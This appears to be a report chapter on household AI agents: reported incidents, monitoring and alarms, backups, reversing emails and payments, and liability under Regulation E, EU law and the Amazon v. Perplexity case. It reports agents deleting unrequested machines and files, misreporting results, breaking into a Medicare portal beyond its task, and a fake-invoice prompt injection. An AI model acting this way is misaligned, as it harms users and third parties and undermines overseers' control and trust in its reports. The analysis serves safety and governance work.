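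Some reports are more seriously misleading. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol warned that the model could be careless with destructive actions and deceptive when reporting its results, according to the Chinese technology site IT168. In one example, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers rented in the cloud) named 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It admitted that work on machine 6 might be lost, but only after the deletion, when it was too late to save it.

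### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR gathered them for a report covering February and March 2026. It scored each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely.

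No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents if someone applied it. This is a good reason to read the log, since an agent that misled its user still left an accurate record of its actions.

But the way METR found the incidents makes this result less reassuring. Eighteen came from METR's own capability evaluations, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. An agent that had wiped its logs might have left nothing for anyone to report. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't disclose or catch.

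The catalogue also can't show how often agents misbehave. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, but included only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic's models account for most of the public cases, but this may be because Anthropic publishes more detail. Claude Opus 4.7 did the finer scoring, although seven of the incidents involved that model.

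In a 2025 survey reported by the BBC, about four in five companies using agents said that an agent had done something unintended. SailPoint, the company behind the survey, sells software that controls access to company systems, so it benefits from alarming answers. "Unintended" can also mean anything from opening the wrong folder to revealing a password, and companies could report only what they had noticed. Surprises seem to have been common, but a household can't use the figure to estimate how likely its own agent is to do harm.

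### A breach that went unnoticed for 54 days

The Medicare case shows how important METR's condition is that someone applies the monitoring. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics.

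The model had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that it ran commands there, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI says the model was looking for its answer throughout, which would make this an overeager action.

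The break-in happened on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. Press accounts differ on when OpenAI found out, and TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives both July and mid-August. According to IT-Online, which relays at length OpenAI's 28 September statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI identified the activity in mid-August. Documents released in the Australian parliament on 23 November show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

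The July date probably comes from the attack on Hugging Face that Forlini (2026) described in Fortune. The attack prompted OpenAI to start reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs.

By Australian dates, 54 days passed between the break-in and when OpenAI recorded it internally. OpenAI must have kept some record of the run in June, because in August it reconstructed the episode from old runs. But nobody had looked at that record, and no alarm had prompted anyone to.

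### From logs to alarms

Searching old logs is slow and expensive. OpenAI has been using about 7,000 specialised chips and spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review around 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

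Reviews that rely on AI can also contain mistakes. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days of supervised access and said they couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. US congressman Greg Casar cited both facts in a letter pressing for more disclosure.

An alarm can alert staff while the agent is still running. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for an urgent review. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI also says the newer monitoring detected a model getting live internet access during another training run, in time for people to stop it. That one detection is encouraging,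 but only OpenAI knows how many such cases the alarm has missed.

In the Medicare case, an alarm could have sounded before the break-in, because the model had already tried and failed to get past access controls elsewhere. Refused actions can warn a household too. One refused payment may be a misread invoice, but if the agent then tries a new payee, the bank's website and a password reset, it is trying to get round the limit. The harness could pause it after the second attempt and message someone.

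The household should also switch on the bank's own alerts, which still work if the harness fails. It shouldn't ask for an alert about everything, though, because people stop reading alerts, just as they stop reading approval prompts, when they get too many. Alerts for payments to new payees, refused actions and emails that mention a cancellation would be a reasonable start.

The organization an agent deals with may never notice anything wrong. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. An insurer is even less likely to question a cancellation from the household's agent, because it comes from the customer's usual address and looks like any other.

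### Stopping the agent

Telling an agent to stop is only an instructed limit, which the agent can ignore. When OpenClaw ignored Summer Yue's instructions to stop, she could still shut down the computer it ran on. That wouldn't work for one of OpenAI's dots, which run in the cloud.

The most dependable way to stop an agent is to cancel its access at the bank and the email provider, because those companies will then refuse its requests even if the harness is faulty. Cancelling is much quicker if the agent has a token rather than the password. The household should practise cancelling access once before it has to, since few people know where their bank lists connected apps.

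Cutting off an agent's access can leave a job half done. The agent may have cancelled a family's old home insurance but not yet bought the new policy, leaving them uninsured. It may have scheduled a payment that the bank will make whether or not the agent is running. Someone therefore has to read the last entries in the log and finish or undo the work by hand.

A shutdown can also disrupt people who did nothing wrong. Executives at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, discussed the effects of taking the statistics portal offline before doing so on 15 September. OpenAI has paused training and evaluation that involves tools for its most capable models, a costly step for a company that sells agents. A household loses little by stopping its agent for a week, perhaps a few dollars of savings, so it can do so on suspicion alone.

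### Backups have to come first

In July 2026, several users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the model had deleted their files or databases without asking. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI startup OthersideAI, wrote that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a developer, said he had lost his whole production database, the live one his software used. Another developer, Joey Kudish, also lost files but wrote that he would "be fine" because he had backups.

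The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautions that there is no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault, since many other things affect how an AI system behaves. The reports are still plausible, because OpenAI had said in its system card that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although it also said that destructive actions should be rare.

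Kudish expected to recover because he had made copies beforehand. A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent can delete it along with the original. A folder that syncs between a laptop and the cloud isn't enough on its own, because deleting a file in one place deletes it in the other.

The household must also keep each backup for longer than it takes to notice a deletion, or it can't be sure of recovering the file. With daily backups kept for 30 days, it would lose at most a day's changes to the file if it noticed the deletion within a week. If it took 54 days to notice, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, every remaining backup would date from after the deletion.

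### A file, an email and a bank transfer

Backups don't help with most of what the household's agent does, because its actions affect other people:

| Action | How to reverse it | Who has to cooperate | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted file | Restore a backup | Nobody, if the household has the backup | Loss of any changes since the backup |
| Sent email | Send a correction | The recipient | The recipient has read it and may have acted on it |
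| Completed bank transfer | Get the money sent back | The recipient, or the banks | Fees, a delay, or the loss of the whole sum |

A restored file is as good as the original, but a correction to an email can't make the recipient forget a medical secret or the most the user would pay. If the email cancelled the user's home insurance, the insurer might reinstate the policy, but it might charge more or refuse to cover a pipe that burst in the meantime.

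A bank transfer falls between the two. Money is replaceable, so the household loses little if the recipient returns it promptly, as the water company probably will. But a thief may have moved the money within minutes, and the household then bears the loss unless the banks can recover the money or someone else is liable.

The household can make emails and payments easier to reverse by delaying them. The harness could hold each email for an hour, or the payment tool could schedule payments for the next day. Until the email or payment goes out, cancelling it undoes it completely. This takes less attention than an approval prompt because the action goes ahead unless someone objects.

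A delay helps only if someone checks the queue in time. Suppose the household checks it once a day and the agent's actions are spread evenly over 24 hours. A 24-hour delay would give someone a chance to stop every bad action, while a one-hour delay would do so for only one in 24. A daily check is reasonable for small payments to known companies. Contracts should still wait for someone's approval, because otherwise a missed check could bind the household for two years.

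### Telling the people affected

People can't protect themselves from a mistake they haven't heard about. The Medicare timeline, in Australian dates, shows where the time went:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
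| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |

Most reports put the gap between the breach and the email at 84 days, because they count from 18 June, the American date. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. During that time, on 1 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and the breach didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a report in Guardian Australia.

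ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes other people's time and a vague warning is hard to act on, but the extra weeks didn't produce a reliable notice. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In between, officials repeated the email's assurance in a briefing to their minister. The delay also left the portal online with a flaw that someone else could have found.

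OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day. Kwon said OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The agency itself took until the fifth day to confirm the flaw, then rated the incident as low impact. A phone call to someone senior might have saved several of those days.

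Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it had alerted the New South Wales government to a more recent incident within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is one case, and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. A catalogue like METR's relies mostly on what companies publish, so it would miss such an incident until a reporter found it.

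The household has less to investigate and fewer reasons to wait. If its agent has cancelled the insurance, someone should phone the insurer before reading the rest of the log, say that nobody in the family approved this, and ask for written confirmation that the cover continues. If the agent has sent a relative's medical letter to a supplier, someone should tell the relative the same day, even if nobody knows yet who else received it.

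## What the law asks and who pays for a wrong action

Suppose the household's agent pays $900 to an energy broker that nobody in the family wanted to hire. The agent owns nothing, and a court can order only a person or an organisation to cover the loss. That could be the household that used the agent, the company that sold it, the developer that trained the model, the bank or the broker. Courts usually begin with what somebody decided or neglected to do, but perhaps none of these parties decided to make the payment.

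### Harm without a culprit

Fraud generally requires that someone knew a statement was false. A customer who invents a rival offer to get cheaper broadband knows she is lying, but if her AI agent invents the offer, she may never see the email. The broadband company has then lost money because of a false claim, but possibly nobody has committed fraud. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) acknowledges that many areas of law depend on ideas such as intent, which are hard to apply to an AI system.

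Blaming the software has not worked well as a defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A household whose agent writes to an insurer is in a similar position to the airline, because the agent writes on the household's behalf. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, so the case is a weak guide to how an American judge would treat a payment made by an agent.

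### Borrowing the rules for human agents

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on economics and on agency law, an old branch of law. Economists call it a "principal-agent problem" when things go wrong because one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and better information. Agency law is the set of rules that courts have developed for such relationships, such as those between clients and lawyers. The standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which judges often follow.

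A human agent must tell the principal anything important that the agent knows or should know. For example, an insurance broker who learns that a new policy excludes floods must tell the client. Kolt finds this duty hard to apply to AI because researchers can't yet reliably determine what a model knows or whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

The rules on authority are easier to apply to AI agents. A human agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and must sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from $100,000, without saying which platform, what to sell or how to market it. "Get my monthly bills down" leaves similar gaps, and a court could fill them by asking what a reasonable agent would have understood. Under that test, the agent might be allowed to cancel an unused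 streaming service, but almost certainly not the home insurance.

Agency law also requires loyalty, so human agents may not use gaps in their instructions to benefit themselves or anyone else without the principal's consent. If the maker of a bill-cutting AI agent earned commission from one energy supplier, the agent might recommend that supplier even when another was cheaper. A human broker who did the same for a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty.

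Principals normally control human agents by rewarding good work, watching them and penalising misconduct. Kolt doubts these methods will work well on AI agents, which act very fast and in large numbers and make decisions that people struggle to interpret. Penalties can still influence the companies behind the agents. If the company selling the agent had to refund the $900, it would have a reason to build an agent that asks first, whereas a household that bears the loss can do little to improve the product.

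The Restatement, published in 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, mentions a proposal to change the law so that programs count as agents. The change could matter to the household if its AI agent signs a two-year broadband contract. If the law treats the program as an instrument, the household has in effect signed the contract itself. If a human agent had signed without authority, the household could sometimes escape the contract, unless the broadband company had good reason to believe that the agent had authority.

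American law already allows software to form contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act doesn't specify when an action that a user didn't want is attributable to that user. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists this among the unanswered questions, along with how users, developers and intermediaries should share the cost of harm and whether any of them could face criminal charges.

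### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing the problem before any harm occurs by designing agents to obey the law. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes the proposal, an agent should refuse an illegal action even when it would benefit its user.

One argument for constraining AI agents starts from how the law treats human agents. An employee who commits a crime for an employer is personally responsible for it, which makes employees less willing to do so. Agency law developed from that assumption, and it prevents employers from profiting by having someone else do the harm. An AI agent has no fear of punishment, so without some other deterrent, a dishonest user gets a very capable assistant that will do what an employee would refuse.

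A law-following agent would refuse to claim a low-income discount that the household didn't qualify for, even if a family member asked it to. This would protect suppliers and taxpayers from the household, which most of the household's own limits aren't meant to do. But training a model to refuse would still be only an instructed limit.

The law is also often too vague for an agent to follow mechanically. Whether the household may leave its lodger off an insurance form can depend on the questions on the form and whether mentioning the lodger would have affected the price. Kolt thinks a simple rule against illegal conduct would help but expects agents to need subtler ones. Kolt also cites two scholars who believe that legal training for AI could handle most everyday situations but not the ambiguous cases that need a court. An agent can't get a court ruling before it sends an email, and although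 it can ask the household, the household has an interest in the answer.

Laws also differ by place. California generally requires everyone on a confidential phone call to agree before anyone records it, while New York requires only one person's agreement. An agent that recorded its calls with a supplier would have to know where both parties were and which state's law applied. It could comply here by always following the stricter rule, but it would then refuse to do many lawful things, and this approach fails when one country requires what another forbids. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* objects more broadly that proposals of this kind rely on the common law of countries such as the United States and leave out civil, religious and customary law.

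Someone also has to decide what an unclear law means. If a developer trains a model to adopt one reading of a disputed law, millions of agents will apply that reading before any judge has considered it. Lawyers also interpret unclear laws for their clients, but clients can consult another lawyer, and lawyers don't all make the same mistake at once.

Even perfect obedience to the law would not prevent every harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that an act can be harmless when a person does it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A customer has the right to question a water bill, but a million agents questioning every bill could bring the complaints system to a halt.

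These objections are strongest against an agent that has to judge every legal question itself. They are weak against one that refuses to commit clear violations, such as lying to get a discount or using somebody else's identity, and asks about the rest.

### Following the $900 under Regulation E

In the United States, the household's claim against its bank depends mainly on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumers' accounts. Suppose the household gave its agent the bank login and told it never to spend more than $200 without asking, and the agent then paid the broker $900 from the current account.

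Under the regulation, which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. An access device is a card, code or other means of starting a transfer, so it includes a login.

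The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, covers almost this situation in *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. If a consumer lets someone such as a relative or co-worker make transfers, and that person exceeds what the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" until the bank has notice. The household's $200 limit would therefore not help its claim against the bank, and the household would bear the whole $900.

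Arguing that the agent, unlike a relative or co-worker, is not a person probably wouldn't help the household. The copy of the regulation published by Lexaris defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software, but a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiates it. If the agent is just a tool, the household arguably made the payment itself, and if the company behind the agent made it, the household gave that company the login. A court could still read the regulation in the household's favour, since the drafters were not thinking of software that chooses its own payments.

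The regulation caps what a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers. After the theft of a card or login, the cap is $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and $500 if the consumer takes longer. If a bank statement shows an unauthorised transfer and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, the consumer can lose everything a thief takes after those 60 days. According to a guide on Mondaq, the legal cap for credit cards is usually $50, and many card issuers voluntarily offer more protection.

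A customer who is tricked into revealing a login is still protected. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) notes that the official interpretation supports this, although the plain wording might suggest otherwise because the customer did hand over the login. The table applies the rules to five versions of the payment, each for $900.

| What happened | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
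| The household types its password into a fake bank page and a thief takes the money | The household loses $50 if it reports the theft in time |
| A hacker steals the password from the agent's maker and takes the money | The same, because the household never gave the hacker the login |
| The agent uses the login it was given and ignores its spending limit | The household loses $900 |
| The agent does this after the household has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | The bank bears the loss, unless the household benefits from the payment |
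| A planted instruction in a fake invoice gets the agent to pay a thief | Undecided |

The fake invoice is hard to classify because the thief never had the login. The household could argue that the thief initiated the transfer by manipulating the agent, and the bank could answer that the household's own agent made it. The household would have a much better claim if the thief had used the planted instruction to get the password from the agent and then logged in to make the transfer.

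Under the commentary, the household remains liable for the agent's transfers until the bank has notice, so telling the bank matters more than disconnecting the agent in its app. The household should contact the bank first and keep a record of doing so. A read-only connection avoids the issue because it can't start a transfer and so isn't an access device.

A household that loses against the bank can still ask the broker to return the money, or claim against the company that sold the agent if that company's terms and consumer law allow it. Mondaq explains that a card issuer usually refunds an unauthorised purchase first, then recovers the money from the shop unless the shop can show that the customer approved the purchase. This gives shops a reason to block agents that can't prove whom they are acting for.

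### What the banks' new terms add

After the disputes of October 2026, several banks rewrote their terms to cover agents. Under a JPMorgan Chase agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, customers who give an agent access authorise everything it does, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Wells Fargo's terms apply from 24 November 2026, and its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* warns that the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer. A Citi spokesperson said that customers who give agents access are responsible for what happens through those agents, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

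| Bank | May an outside agent log in as the customer? | Losses that the terms place on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | All, including those from actions nobody intended |
| Citi | No | All, even if someone hacks the agent |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, but the bank may block it | All, even if the agent exceeds its instructions |

PNC and Citizens have taken much the same position as Citi. Bank of America warned customers on 27 October not to give agents their logins, Realtid's *Bankerna* reports. It was still working out who should be liable for payments that agents make, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The retailer Target now treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised under its customer agreement, Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports.

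These terms change little when an agent overspends, because the official commentary already leaves the customer liable. They matter more where they make the customer liable for more than the regulation does, although the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement from waiving the rights it gives consumers. If a hacker steals a Citi customer's login from the agent's maker and uses it to transfer money, the transfer looks unauthorised under the wording of Regulation E, regardless of Citi's terms. But the customer might have to argue this in court, and many would probably give up when the bank pointed to the agreement.

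Realtid reports that Wells Fargo also requires customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof and produce it on request. The bank's explanation is reasonable, since customers can withdraw permission in the agent's app without the bank seeing it. But in a dispute over an unauthorised transfer, the Act puts the burden of proof on the bank. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if customers can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on. Under Regulation E, the answer should depend on whether the customer had also told the bank.

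The banks have a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, has warned that agents could move money from accounts paying about 0.1% interest to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. The household's $4,000 would then earn at least $132 a year instead of $4. The National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. That is a reason not to let banks alone decide which agents are safe, though their security concerns may still be valid.

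### The same payment in Europe and Britain

EU law gives the household a better starting position. Under the Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The household would argue that it never consented to the $900 payment, while the bank would argue that connecting the agent counted as consent or that sharing a password was gross negligence. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, so courts will have to decide.

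The directive also provides for licensing companies that start payments on a customer's behalf, and requires banks to give them access when the customer agrees. An agent maker with such a licence wouldn't need the customer's password. In the United States, banks were deciding for themselves in October which agents to allow.

Claims against the agent's maker are harder. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, not purely financial loss, so it could help a family whose agent wiped its photographs but not one whose agent paid the wrong broker. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over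 harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and supervise AI systems, and doesn't determine who repays the $900.

Britain has kept similar rules on unauthorised payments, with the customer's liability capped at £35. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This would be valuable protection against fake invoices, for which liability in the United States is undecided. But the scheme covers consumers who were deceived, and it is unclear whether a household qualifies if only its agent was deceived.

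### Whether a website may refuse an agent

A website may object to an agent that its user has authorised. The leading American case began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of accessing those accounts covertly and ignoring requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. It also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't look at advertisements.

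Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" of a violation and temporarily barred the agent from Amazon.

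At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that a user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place on 10 September.

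The ruling was about whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case continues. In September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December, the trial judge dismissed part of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

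The August ruling doesn't oblige shops to serve agents. Amazon had blocked Muse by 21 September, and Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents. Kohl's and United Airlines have since done the same, according to The Blaze (2026). Websites can therefore refuse agents in practice, but the courts haven't settled when a developer breaks the law by getting round a block.

The appeals court noted limits to its decision, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). Where an agent runs may matter. Comet is a browser on the user's own computer, whereas OpenAI's dots run on computers in the cloud, so a court could decide that OpenAI, not the household, accesses the shop. The August reasoning also has a drawback for users, because a household that is considered to be accessing a site that has banned agents may be held responsible for doing so.

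### Making agents traceable and stoppable

Many of these disputes would be simpler if banks and shops could tell which agent was acting and for whom. Kolt describes proposals to give agents identifiers that users and auditors could check. The identifiers would be part of a wider system that attributes actions to particular agents, governs how agents deal with one another, and detects and sometimes reverses harmful actions.

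Payment companies have started building parts of this. Visa is adding credentials that banks can verify when an agent pays, and Mastercard's tokens link a particular agent to a customer's account and to what the customer authorised. Cloudflare's system lets websites recognise traffic from known agents. All three could help a bank or shop tell an authorised agent from a thief. But an identifier doesn't show that the agent is following its user's instructions.

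Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, tries to record the instructions as well. An "Intent Mandate" is a digitally signed record of what the user told the agent to do, and a "Cart Mandate" confirms the particular purchase. If the household had signed a mandate with a $200 limit, it could prove that the $900 payment exceeded the limit. Software that checked the mandate before paying could refuse the payment. But a signed copy of "get my monthly bills down" would prove only that the instruction was vague. Under Regulation E, even a precise mandate might not entitle the household to a refund from its bank.

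In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton goes further and suggests using the payment system to control agents. Denton works at the Bank of England but was not writing on its behalf. Regulators could require agents to use registered wallets, cap each wallet's spending or restrict what it may buy. Payment companies could flag unusual activity and cut off an agent in an emergency. This is attractive because a fairly small number of banks and card networks handle most payments, already monitor them for money laundering, and can restore access if the fears prove exaggerated.

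Agents could get around such controls by using cryptocurrency, and Stein found that new payment tools for agents were moving towards it. Denton answers that agents would still need exchanges to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, so regulators could act there. Regulating exchanges would slow most agents down but might not affect one that bought everything it needed with cryptocurrency. Payment controls also wouldn't stop an agent from sending an email that cancels the home insurance.

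A cap on agents' wallets works only if agents use those wallets. An agent that logged in with the household's password could still spend the full $4,000.
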